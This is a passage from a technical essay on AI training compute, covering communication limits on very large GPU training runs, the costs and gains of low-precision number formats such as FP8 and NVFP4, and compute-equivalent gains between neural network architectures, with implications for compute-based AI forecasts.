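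These methods differ greatly in how much data they move. Epoch AI gives the example of Falcon-180B, which trained on 4,096 GPUs with 64 copies of the model, each spread over eight pipeline stages of eight GPUs. Suppose a developer divides a dense model in the same way over 4,096 H100s. The model has 100 layers and 121 billion parameters, its signals are 12,288 numbers wide, and each batch contains 4 million tokens. At peak speed, the arithmetic for one step takes 0.72 seconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, with 16-bit numbers, give these amounts of communication:

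| Method | Data each GPU receives per step | Time over links between machines (50 GB/s) | Time over links within a machine (450 GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 67 GB | 1.34 s | 0.15 s |
| Data | 7.4 GB | 0.15 s | 0.02 s |
| Pipeline | 0.3 GB | 0.01 s | under 0.001 s |

A standard H100 machine contains eight GPUs joined by Nvidia's fast NVLink, while a slower network, usually InfiniBand, joins the machines. The communication for tensor parallelism between machines would take almost twice as long as the arithmetic, so developers normally keep tensor parallelism within a machine and use the slower network for other kinds of parallelism.

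### Adding chips to a fixed batch

Suppose the developer now wants to finish sooner and adds more copies of the same model, keeping the batch at 4 million tokens. Each copy has fewer tokens to process, but its gradient has as many numbers as before:

| GPUs | Copies of the model | Tokens per copy | Arithmetic per step | Gradient exchange per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 64 | 62,500 | 0.72 s | 0.15 s |
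| 16,384 | 256 | 15,625 | 0.18 s | 0.15 s |
| 65,536 | 1,024 | 3,906 | 0.04 s | 0.15 s |

On 65,536 GPUs, the gradient exchange alone would limit utilisation to about 30 per cent, even if all communication took place during the arithmetic. Using sixteen times as many GPUs would make each step less than five times as fast.

The developer can do better by increasing several forms of parallelism together. For a large cluster training a dense model, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that total traffic is lowest when data and pipeline parallelism each grow with the fourth root of the number of GPUs and tensor parallelism grows with the square root of that number. Communication per GPU still rises relative to arithmetic, but more slowly.

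A larger batch would restore the balance, because each copy would do more arithmetic for the same gradient exchange. The drawback is that larger batches eventually stop improving the model much. A gradient computed from a sample of text is a noisy estimate, and more text makes it more accurate, with diminishing returns. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

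progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

When the batch size equals the noise scale, a step makes half the progress it would make with an unlimited batch. Doubling the batch raises that fraction to two thirds, so twice the arithmetic yields only a third more progress per step. The critical batch size is the point where returns start to fall quickly. Beyond it, each FLOP contributes less to training even if every chip is fully busy, and utilisation figures do not measure this loss.

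### Utilisation in real training runs

Published figures show only a small loss of utilisation on clusters of up to about 16,000 chips. In 2022, Google reported 46 per cent utilisation for its PaLM model on 6,144 TPUs. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta reported 43 per cent on 8,192 H100s and 41 per cent on 16,384, with the same batch size of 16 million tokens. Epoch AI's figures for the Llama run agree. In 72 days, 16,000 GPUs with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each could have performed about 10²⁶ FLOP, and the training run used 40 per cent of that.

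Utilisation in later runs varies more, from 21 per cent for Apertus on 4,096 GPUs to 51 per cent for He and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, but these runs also differ in model size, software and how developers count lost hours. Meta's comparison is more informative about scale because the model and batch stayed the same. When the cluster doubled in size, each FLOP of peak capacity yielded about 5 per cent less useful computation.

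Individual communication operations can lose performance at much smaller scales than whole training runs do. Course slides by Bhatele and Nichols show a benchmark, run on the Frontier supercomputer, of an operation in which every process collects data from all the others. Ideally, performance would stay constant as processes were added, but it fell significantly beyond 256 processes with both software libraries tested. Developers of large models can avoid some of this loss by improving the libraries or by having chips communicate while they compute.

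### A model of much larger runs

Testing the limits directly would take millions of GPUs, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulation. It models a neural network as a stack of matrix multiplications, which account for most of the arithmetic in current designs. Each simulated training run lasts three months and uses 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that a 2022 study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model found to use compute best. In the baseline, the critical batch size is about 4 million tokens for a dense run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP and grows with the sixth root of training compute. The number of layers also increases slowly with model size. For each run, the program searches for the smallest cluster that can finish in time and the best way to divide the work among its chips.

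The main difficulty is that training compute grows with the square of the parameter count, because larger models also need more text. The arithmetic in one layer for one batch grows much more slowly, roughly in proportion to the parameter count. As models grow, the developer has to divide each layer's work among more chips to finish in three months. Eventually each chip's share is so small that moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic.

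Erdil and Schneider-Joseph place the efficient limit where utilisation drops below 80 per cent of what a single GPU can sustain. For dense models, they found these limits:

| Hardware | Largest efficient three-month run |
|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| H100 with all delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| H100 with NVLink between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
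| H100 with both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

The H100 reaches its limit at a smaller scale than the older A100 because its network bandwidth has not kept up with its arithmetic speed. A machine with eight H100s has 3.2 times the arithmetic speed of one with eight A100s but only twice the network bandwidth, in line with the slow growth of interconnect speeds that Gholami and colleagues measured. The H100 is still much faster for any run that both chips can handle efficiently.

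These figures apply to clusters with ordinary InfiniBand between machines. In 2024, Nvidia offered a system that extended NVLink across many machines, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that such links would permit efficient runs of about 10³⁰ FLOP. The newer GB200 racks, which link 72 GPUs instead of the eight in an H100 machine, should also raise the limit.

The estimate is rough in any case. In a simplified version of the model, the limit is proportional to

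(batch size × training time / number of layers)²

so a threefold error in any of these changes the result ninefold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect their simplified formula to be right only within one or two orders of magnitude. The full simulation also leans towards optimism: it assumes that chips never fail, that all experts are equally busy and that most communication can take place during arithmetic.

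### A falling exchange rate and a hard limit

Past the efficient limit, a developer can still train a larger model by buying more chips, but each chip contributes less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that when bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilisation typically falls in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. Ten times as much useful arithmetic per second would then take 22 to 32 times as many GPUs, making each useful FLOP two to three times as expensive. A forecaster can account for this by assuming lower utilisation for very large runs.

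In Epoch AI's model, a three-month training run cannot exceed about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, however many chips it uses. Some calculations must run in sequence, because each layer needs the previous layer's output and each step needs the parameters from the step before. Epoch AI's example is a network with 120 layers and two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction (forward and backward), or 480 in sequence. If each takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so three months allow at most about 1.8 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the run can process 7.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for a network of about 400 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Training that network would take roughly 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

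The ceiling depends on the length of the run and the ratio of tokens to parameters. If training lasts six months instead of three, the number of possible steps doubles. The developer can then double both the tokens and the parameters, which raises the ceiling fourfold. Epoch AI finds that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so a fixed three months may be too strict. However, many developers use far more than 20 tokens per parameter to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Apertus was trained on about 214 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the maximum number of tokens stays the same, but the model is about a tenth as large and the ceiling falls to around 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

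A forecaster who multiplies spending by FLOP per dollar and a constant utilisation would miss this ceiling. Several of Cotra's requirements exceed it, including the median of 10³² FLOP for her short-horizon neural-network anchor, but her figures assume the algorithms of 2020. If efficiency doubled every two and a half years, the short-horizon model would need about 1.6 × 10³⁰ physical FLOP by 2035, which is below the ceiling but above the efficient limit for H100s. Her long-horizon median of 10³⁷ would need about 19 doublings, or 47 years, to come within reach of a three-month run. For requirements that large, the ceiling could determine whether the forecast produces any date, unless developers change how they train.

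### Larger batches and shallower models

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider changes to training more promising than better hardware. If the critical batch size grows faster than they assumed, developers can process more text in parallel and take fewer steps. They tested a steeper relationship that DeepSeek's researchers reported, in which the batch size grows with roughly the cube root of compute. This raised the efficient limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, a result they regard as rather optimistic.

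In a separate study, Zhang and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows almost in proportion to the square root of the number of training tokens. For a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, this implies a batch of about 105 million tokens, compared with 27 million in the baseline. When Epoch AI used this relationship in the model, the efficient limit rose to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. All of these relationships come from much smaller runs, and their disagreement at larger scales shifts the limit by five orders of magnitude, more than any of the hardware improvements in the table.

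Developers could also build wider models with fewer layers. In the simplified formula, halving the number of layers raises both limits fourfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much ability a model loses by having fewer layers. They inferred their own rule for the number of layers from the models in the Chinchilla study, which did not test whether those shapes were the best. Training on fewer tokens per parameter would also help, but according to the Chinchilla results it would produce a weaker model with the same compute.

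### How close current runs are

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The efficient limit for H100s is 40 times higher, and the ceiling is 40,000 times higher. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would reach the efficient limit about 2.3 years after Grok 4 and the ceiling after about 6.6 years.

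Many leading models are further below the H100 limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, states that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than a two-hundredth of the limit. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, guesses that Anthropic's next larger model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about a thirteenth of the limit.

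Clusters large enough to approach the limit are under construction. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP per run, three months of that capacity would amount to about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Separate runs could use that capacity without communicating with each other, but a single run would need all its chips to exchange results at every step.

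Epoch AI projected in 2024 that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. It expected electricity to be the first constraint and chip production the second, and estimated that latency would limit runs to between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. A run of the projected size would be ten times larger than the largest that H100s with ordinary networking could handle efficiently, so its cost would depend heavily on faster links or larger batches.

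## Number formats and what counts as one operation

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, twice as many on 8-bit numbers and about a fifteenth as many on ordinary 32-bit numbers. A number format specifies how many bits represent each number and how the chip uses them. Shorter formats are faster and use less memory, but they round more coarsely, so a network may need more operations to learn as much.

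### Range and precision

A floating-point format uses one bit for the sign and divides the rest between an exponent and a fraction. For all but the smallest values:

value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^exponent

For example, 6 is (1 + 0.5) × 2². The exponent bits determine the format's range, and the fraction bits (also called the mantissa) determine how close together its values are.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap between values from 1 to 2 |
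|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0000001 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.008 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

BF16 keeps the range of FP32 but loses most of its precision. Rounding π gives 3.140625 in BF16, 3.25 in the E4M3 version of FP8 and 3 in FP4.

Shorter numbers need smaller circuits. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) cites an estimate that a 64-bit multiplier takes up about five times as much area as a 32-bit one, with a similar ratio between 32 and 16 bits. A chip also needs room for storage and wiring, and in practice designers roughly double the peak operations per second each time they halve the bits. Halving the bits also halves the bytes a program has to move, so memory-bound work can run up to twice as fast.

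Chip makers can depart from this pattern. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a study by Nvidia, FP4 is four times as fast as BF16 on the GB200 and six times as fast on the GB300. The GB300's 50 per cent advantage in arithmetic exists only at 4 bits. Dividing each rack's FP4 peak by its factor gives the same BF16 peak for both, 180 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Vendors may also assume sparsity in their headline figures. Nvidia's recent chips can skip half of the multiplications in a matrix if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives a 16-bit peak of about 1,979 × 10¹² FLOP/s on this basis, twice the peak for the ordinary, dense matrices that developers usually use in training. Epoch AI uses dense figures in its dataset. A forecaster who mixed sparse and dense figures would be wrong by a factor of two, or about nine months in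 Cotra's model.

### Block scaling

FP4 has only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The numbers in a network vary far more widely, so the software divides them into small blocks and stores a scale factor for each block. Nvidia's chips support two such formats. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 numbers, and its scale factors have to be powers of two. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and stores each block's scale factor in FP8, which allows values between powers of two. It also stores one FP32 scale factor for the whole matrix.

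Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.9. NVFP4 maps it to 6, the largest FP4 value, with a scale factor of about 0.15. Another number in the block, 0.4, becomes 2.67 and rounds to 3, which the chip reads back as 0.45. A third number, 0.03, becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. MXFP4 would typically round the scale factor up to 0.25. The 0.9 then becomes 3.6 and rounds to 4, which the chip reads back as 1.0, and the block never uses the value 6. In either format, one unusually large number can make small numbers in the same block round to zero, but smaller blocks limit how many numbers it affects.

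Including its share of the scale factors, a number takes about 4.5 bits in NVFP4 and 4.25 in MXFP4. The chip multiplies the 4-bit numbers but adds up the products at higher precision. Each multiplication and each addition counts as one FLOP, so a total of "FP4 operations" combines 4-bit multiplications with higher-precision additions.

### How much of the growth is a change of unit

Epoch AI used the specifications of 47 AI accelerators released between 2010 and 2023 to compare each chip's peak speed in shorter number formats with its peak speed in FP32. Moving from FP32 to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, circuits specialised for matrix multiplication, raised peak speed about eightfold on average and about 15-fold on the H100. Epoch AI summarised this gain as roughly tenfold, based on limited data. Moving from FP32 to 8-bit integers raised peak speed about 13-fold on average. These averages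 exclude chips that gained nothing from shorter formats.

Halving the number of bits explains only part of an eightfold gain. Much of the rest came from the tensor cores, which do not handle ordinary FP32. Both parts of the gain came with a switch to a different kind of operation. FP32 performance was doubling every 2.3 years, and at that rate an eightfold gain would take about seven years.

Long-run trends that use the fastest number format available at the time include the jump from moving to 16 bits. Without that jump, Gholami and colleagues' 60,000-fold rise in peak FLOP/s would be at most 6,000-fold, or 2.4x every two years instead of 3.0x. Format changes also increase measured growth over shorter periods. Each GPU in a GB300 rack has an FP4 peak of 15 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 15 times the H100's 16-bit peak, but its BF16 peak is only about 2.5 times the H100's.

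The number format can change which chip is the best value. In Epoch AI's data, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX delivered the most FP32 operations per dollar, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 was about ten times better value for 4-bit integer operations.

Switching to a smaller number format can still be real progress, even though it changes the unit. If a network learns as much from a 16-bit operation as from a 32-bit one, a forecaster can count the whole gain in operations, as long as the requirement is also counted in 16-bit operations. If the network learns less, the forecaster needs to know how many 16-bit operations it takes to replace one 32-bit operation.

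### An exchange rate for precision

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to measure what low precision costs. They trained 465 language models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. In different runs, they rounded the weights, the activations (the signals between layers) and the attention cache to between 3 and 12 bits, and they used BF16 as the baseline. They then fitted a formula for the loss L, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

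L = A / N_eff^α + B / D^β + E

D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants. N_eff is the effective parameter count, the size of a high-precision model that would do equally well on the same data. If all three parts of the model use P bits,

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

where γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. Each additional bit helps less than the one before.

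This formula implies a simple exchange rate. Let f stand for N_eff/N. By the 6ND rule, a high-precision model of size N_eff takes f times as many operations to train as the low-precision model of size N. One low-precision operation is therefore worth f high-precision ones, whatever the size of the run. With Kumar and colleagues' full set of fitted constants, f is 0.99 at 16 bits, 0.83 at 8 bits and 0.19 at 4 bits. Multiplying by the speed of each format gives the net gain:

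| Format | Speed relative to 16 bits | f | Net gain over 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 8 bits | 2 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| 4 bits (GB200) | 4 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| 4 bits (GB300) | 6 | 0.19 | 1.15 |

For example, a developer who switches from 16 to 8 bits needs a model with 20 per cent more parameters to reach the same loss on the same text. The run takes 20 per cent more operations, but each takes half as long, so training finishes in 60 per cent of the time. At 4 bits, the model has to be 5.2 times as large as at 16 bits, and training it on a GB200 takes 30 per cent longer.

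Kumar and colleagues assumed that the compute an operation uses is proportional to its number of bits, and they calculated that 7 to 8 bits make the best use of compute, however much is available. They tested this with floating-point formats on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and found an optimum close to this prediction.

The values of f are much less certain than the general pattern. The main experiments used integer formats, rounded only the forward pass and simulated low precision on ordinary hardware. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that this kind of formula deviated significantly from floating-point training results, particularly at low precision. Better training methods also raise f. With the method in *QuEST* (2025), training stayed stable even with 1-bit weights and activations, and the best trade-off was at about 4 bits. The exchange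 rate between formats therefore depends on the software used and improves with algorithmic progress.

### Training in four bits

Nvidia's 2025 study tested FP4 at a much larger scale, training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and comparing it with an FP8 version. The NVFP4 model's loss was less than 1 per cent higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5 per cent higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58 per cent and the FP8 model 62.62. On coding, they averaged 56.7 and 59.5 per cent respectively, a difference the researchers suspect is partly noise.

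The researchers needed several techniques to achieve this. Before rounding some of the numbers, the software applies a random Hadamard transform, which mixes neighbouring values to spread out outliers. It rounds gradients up or down at random, with probabilities that make the errors average out. Linear layers do most of the matrix multiplication, and the software keeps about 16 per cent of them, along with attention, at higher precision. When the researchers used FP4 for every linear layer, training diverged, meaning the loss rose instead of falling.

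The layers kept at higher precision reduce the overall speedup. If 15 per cent of the arithmetic stays in BF16 and the rest runs four times as fast, the whole takes 0.15 + 0.85/4 = 36 per cent of the original time, a speedup of 2.8. On a GB300, where the rest would run six times as fast, the overall speedup would be 3.4.

In the same study, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, once in each of BF16, NVFP4 and MXFP4. The loss was about 1.5 per cent higher in NVFP4 than in BF16, and about 2.5 per cent higher in MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36 per cent more tokens to reach the same loss as the NVFP4 model. Although both formats use 4-bit numbers and have the same peak speed, reaching that loss took 1.36 MXFP4 operations for every NVFP4 operation.

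This result also gives a rough exchange rate with BF16. If making up one percentage point of loss takes 36 per cent more tokens, making up 1.5 points takes about 59 per cent more. Dividing the speedups by 1.59 leaves a net gain of about 1.7 times on a GB200 and 2.2 times on a GB300. The true gain is probably lower, because additional tokens bring diminishing returns. FP8 is twice as fast as BF16, so on a GB200 the switch from 8 to 4 bits may have gained little or nothing in training after adjusting for quality.

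Researchers have since narrowed the gap. In *Quartet II*, Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues (2026) introduced a way to round gradients that avoids systematic bias and has less than half the error of random rounding. Their software for Nvidia's Blackwell chips ran up to 4.2 times as fast as BF16. They trained models of up to 1.9 billion parameters on 38 billion tokens, using FP4 in all linear layers.

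Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined this method with others and tested it on longer runs in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*. An 8-billion-parameter model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens when every layer used FP4, although such a recipe had worked in the smaller experiments. Training remained stable when the last 15 per cent of the network used BF16. They also found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker ones often looked better at first. An exchange rate measured in a short run can therefore be misleading.

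Nvidia has also used NVFP4 for full-scale models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model that has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. Nvidia trained Ultra on 20 trillion tokens, which took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule.

| Source | Model | Training tokens | Excess loss relative to BF16 |
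|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion parameters, dense | 1 trillion | about 1.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, dense | 1 trillion | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 1 trillion | under 0.81% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 20 trillion | under 0.4% on average |

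The figure for Ultra comes from a weaker comparison than the others. Nvidia took the model at three points during training, switched it to BF16 and continued for 74 billion tokens, rather than training a second copy entirely in BF16. A model trained in BF16 from the start might have done better than these short branches.

### Whether the exchange rate changes with scale

In Kumar and colleagues' formula, a larger model can always make up for low precision, at the same rate for every budget. Kim, Saha and colleagues argue in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) that low precision does some damage that neither more parameters nor more data can remove. They add two terms to the loss for this damage, one for rounding in the forward pass and one for rounding in the backward pass.

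A simple example has one weight, whose ideal value is 0.25, and a number format that allows only whole numbers. The loss is the squared distance from 0.25, so the best available value is 0, with a loss of 1/16. During training, the software keeps an exact copy of the weight and rounds it for each calculation. While the rounded weight is 0, every update pushes the exact copy upwards, until it rounds to 1, where the loss is 9/16. The next update then pushes it back down. The rounded weight spends a quarter of its time at 1, so the average loss is 3/16, three times the lowest the format allows, however long training lasts.

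Kim and colleagues fitted their formula to 375 training runs. It predicted the loss of larger models and longer runs more accurately than an earlier formula without the permanent terms. These terms make up a growing share of the loss as the budget grows and the other terms shrink, so higher precision eventually becomes worth the slower arithmetic. If NVFP4 is three times as fast as BF16 and an 8-bit format is 1.8 times as fast, then by their formula 8 bits is the better choice for the forward pass above a budget of about 10²⁰ FLOP, and for both passes above about 5 × 10²².

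Nemotron 3 Ultra used far more compute than that, so the study's prediction implies that Nvidia should have trained it in 8 bits, but that prediction extrapolates from runs of at most about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The small loss gap that Nvidia measured for Ultra doesn't show whether 8 bits would have been better either, because at that scale even a gap of a few tenths of a per cent could take a lot of compute to close.

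*Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) analyses a simplified theoretical model of training with random rounding and concludes that low precision need not cause a permanent error if the model's width and the training time both grow with the compute budget. But it also finds that where the rounding happens can change how quickly the error falls as compute increases. The exchange rate between formats could therefore change with scale even without a permanent error, so forecasters could not safely extrapolate it from small experiments.

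### Low precision after training

Developers can also train a model at high precision and then round its weights to make it cheaper to run. Kumar and colleagues found that rounding does more harm to models trained on more tokens per parameter, perhaps because their weights contain more information. Past a certain point, further training before rounding made the rounded model worse. In their experiments, the effect was large only at low precision, and became noticeable at around 5 bits for models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter.

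Current models lose little performance when run at 4 bits. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares 16-bit (BF16) and 4-bit (NVFP4) versions of the same model. Both solved 52.2 per cent of the programming tasks in SWE-Bench Verified. The NVFP4 version did worse on Terminal-Bench (22.1 per cent against 24.4) and better on GDPval (19.1 against 17.2). Lower precision could also offset the gain in speed by making answers longer, but the average length changed by less than 10 per cent on all three tests. A 4-bit operation is therefore nearly as useful as a 16-bit one for running a trained model, though it may be considerably less useful for training.

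### The precision of a brain-based estimate

Cotra's formula has no term for the number format. The brain has no number format, so to express its activity in FLOP, a researcher has to decide how precisely a computer would need to represent the signals between neurons. A few bits might be enough if those signals are noisy, but the computer might need 16 or 32 bits if small differences matter.

A forecaster can choose a number format without noticing, simply by choosing a figure for hardware performance. Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a V100 is close to the chip's 16-bit peak on tensor cores, while its FP32 peak is about a sixth of that figure. Using the higher figure to price a brain-based compute requirement assumes that 16-bit operations are enough. If the work needed FP32, it would cost about six times as much, which would push the forecast date back by about two years while Cotra's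 trends last. If 4-bit operations were just as good as 16-bit ones, a chip that performs four times as many of them would bring the date forward by about a year and a half.

These shifts are small compared with a distribution that spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, so the missing format matters little by itself. But it biases a forecast that takes the requirement from 16-bit experiments and the supply from a new chip's peak FP4 speed. On the rough estimate above, the GB200's fourfold peak speedup becomes about 1.7-fold in training, and the GB300's sixfold speedup becomes about 2.2-fold. Using the peaks would overstate supply by a factor of 2.3 to 2.8 and make the forecast about a year too early.

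Forecasters could also count the gain from FP4 training twice. FP4 training needs both new circuits and new training techniques, so a forecaster could credit the gain either to cheaper hardware or to better algorithms. Crediting it to both would overstate effective compute.

### The limit to shorter formats

Number formats went from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and only two more are possible, which would bring them to 1 bit. If each doubled the speed without any loss of quality, together they would increase it fourfold, equivalent to about a year and a half of growth in Cotra's supply of compute. The actual gain is likely to be smaller, since in *QuEST* 4 bits were already slightly better than 3 once the loss of quality was included.

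Chip makers can still speed up FP4 by giving it more chip area, as Nvidia did with the GB300, but that is ordinary hardware progress and leaves less area for other uses. Sparsity in its current form offers at most another factor of two, and that gain is also available only once.

The limit matters most for long extrapolations. At Gholami and colleagues' rate of 3.0x every two years, peak performance would rise about 240-fold in a decade. Excluding the move from 32 to 16 bits lowers the rate to 2.4x, which gives about 80-fold, a third as much. A forecaster can account for the limit by projecting FLOP per dollar in one fixed format and including any remaining gain from shorter formats as a separate, capped factor.

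## Why different neural network designs get different results from the same compute

Two networks can perform the same number of operations, in the same number format and on the same chips, and still learn different amounts. The difference comes from their architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that determines what each operation computes. Designers often choose an architecture partly because it runs fast on existing chips, but architectures also differ greatly in how much a network learns per operation.

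Researchers measure the difference between two designs by training both at several sizes and comparing the FLOP each one needs to reach the same loss. If an older design needs 10²¹ FLOP and a newer one needs 10²⁰, each FLOP in the newer design achieves as much as ten in the older one. Researchers call the ratio of the two FLOP counts, here 10, a compute-equivalent gain. They also use it to measure changes to the training method.

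### An exchange rate from two power laws

In many experiments, a model's loss falls with training compute C roughly as

L = E + A / C^a

E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The rest shrinks as compute grows, at a rate set by the exponent a. Suppose this formula describes the older design, and a newer one has the constants B and b in place of A and a. The two reach the same loss when

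A / C_old^a = B / C_new^b

Solving for C_new and dividing C_old by the result gives the exchange rate:

C_old / C_new = (A / B)^(1/b) × C_old^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the exchange rate is the same at every scale. For example, if both exponents are 0.093 and A is 10 per cent larger than B, the rate is 1.1^(1/0.093), or about 2.8. The older design then needs about 2.8 times as many FLOP, whether the newer one uses 10²⁰ or 10²⁵. Because the exponent is so small, making up a modest difference in loss takes a lot of compute.

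If the exponents differ, the exchange rate changes with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the constants for two language-model designs. The older one is the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The newer one is the transformer, which uses attention instead. They found A = 39.7 and a = 0.067 for the LSTM, and B = 86.2 and b = 0.093 for a modern transformer. The formula then gives:

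| LSTM's training FLOP | Transformer's FLOP for the same loss | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁷ | 7.4 × 10¹⁵ | 14 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94 |
| 10²² | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 340 |

The rate nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. It falls below 1 under about 10¹³ FLOP, where the LSTM would be the better choice. The largest transformer in the experiment took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule, so the last two rows are extrapolations. Gundlach and colleagues report gains of 7.9 and 29 at two levels of loss, while the rounded constants used here give about 7 and 25.

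### Ten architectures compared

Early work on scaling suggested that a network's design might matter little. A 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan found that the loss of transformer language models followed power laws in model size, data and compute. Changing the models' width or depth had little effect on loss over a wide range of sizes.

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, tested whether this held for more varied designs. They trained over 100 models from ten families, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, for the same number of steps on the same text. After recording each model's loss, they trained the models further on language-understanding tasks and tested them on those tasks. This selection from their results gives FLOP for one forward pass in the study's units. SuperGLUE is one of the test collections.

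| Model | FLOP per pass | Loss | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Small | 3.7 | 2.02 | 65.3 |
| Transformer Base | 11.4 | 1.75 | 74.0 |
| Transformer Large | 34.3 | 1.61 | 78.3 |
| Performer Large | 32.8 | 2.16 | 52.4 |
| Funnel Transformer XL | 40.3 | 1.61 | 68.0 |

The Performer replaces attention with an approximation that takes less compute, which grows only in proportion to the length of the text. In this experiment, the large Performer used nine times as many FLOP as the Small ordinary transformer and still had a higher loss. The smallest ordinary transformer had a loss of 2.47 at 1.21 FLOP, and interpolating between it and the Small version suggests that an ordinary transformer would need only about 2.6 FLOP to match the large Performer's loss. By that estimate, each FLOP in the Performer was worth about 0.08 FLOP in an ordinary transformer.

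The Funnel Transformer shortens the sequence of tokens as it passes through the layers. Its largest version needed about 1.2 times as many FLOP as an ordinary transformer to reach a loss of 1.61. But on SuperGLUE it scored between the Small and Base versions of the ordinary transformer, which used 11 and 3.5 times fewer FLOP. The number of FLOP the Funnel Transformer needs to match an ordinary transformer therefore depends heavily on whether we compare loss or performance on tasks.

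Tay and colleagues also found that the best design could change with scale. At the smallest size, the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had produced, used 8 per cent more FLOP than the ordinary transformer and had a slightly lower loss (2.45 against 2.47). At the largest size, it used 12 per cent more FLOP but had a higher loss (1.55 against 1.49). Of the ten families, the ordinary transformer improved fastest with compute, though others beat it at some sizes. A researcher who compared the designs at only one size could have picked the wrong one for a larger run.

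These models are old and small by current standards, and the fixed number of training steps probably suited some sizes better than others. The results are still useful because the same team trained all the models with the same software and data.

### Many small gains and one large one

The study by Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain a much larger number. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had cut the FLOP needed for a given level of language-model performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out which innovations were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that replace one component of a network at a time with an older or simpler alternative. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3:

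| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Updating parameters with the AdamW method instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| A newer way to represent word order (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
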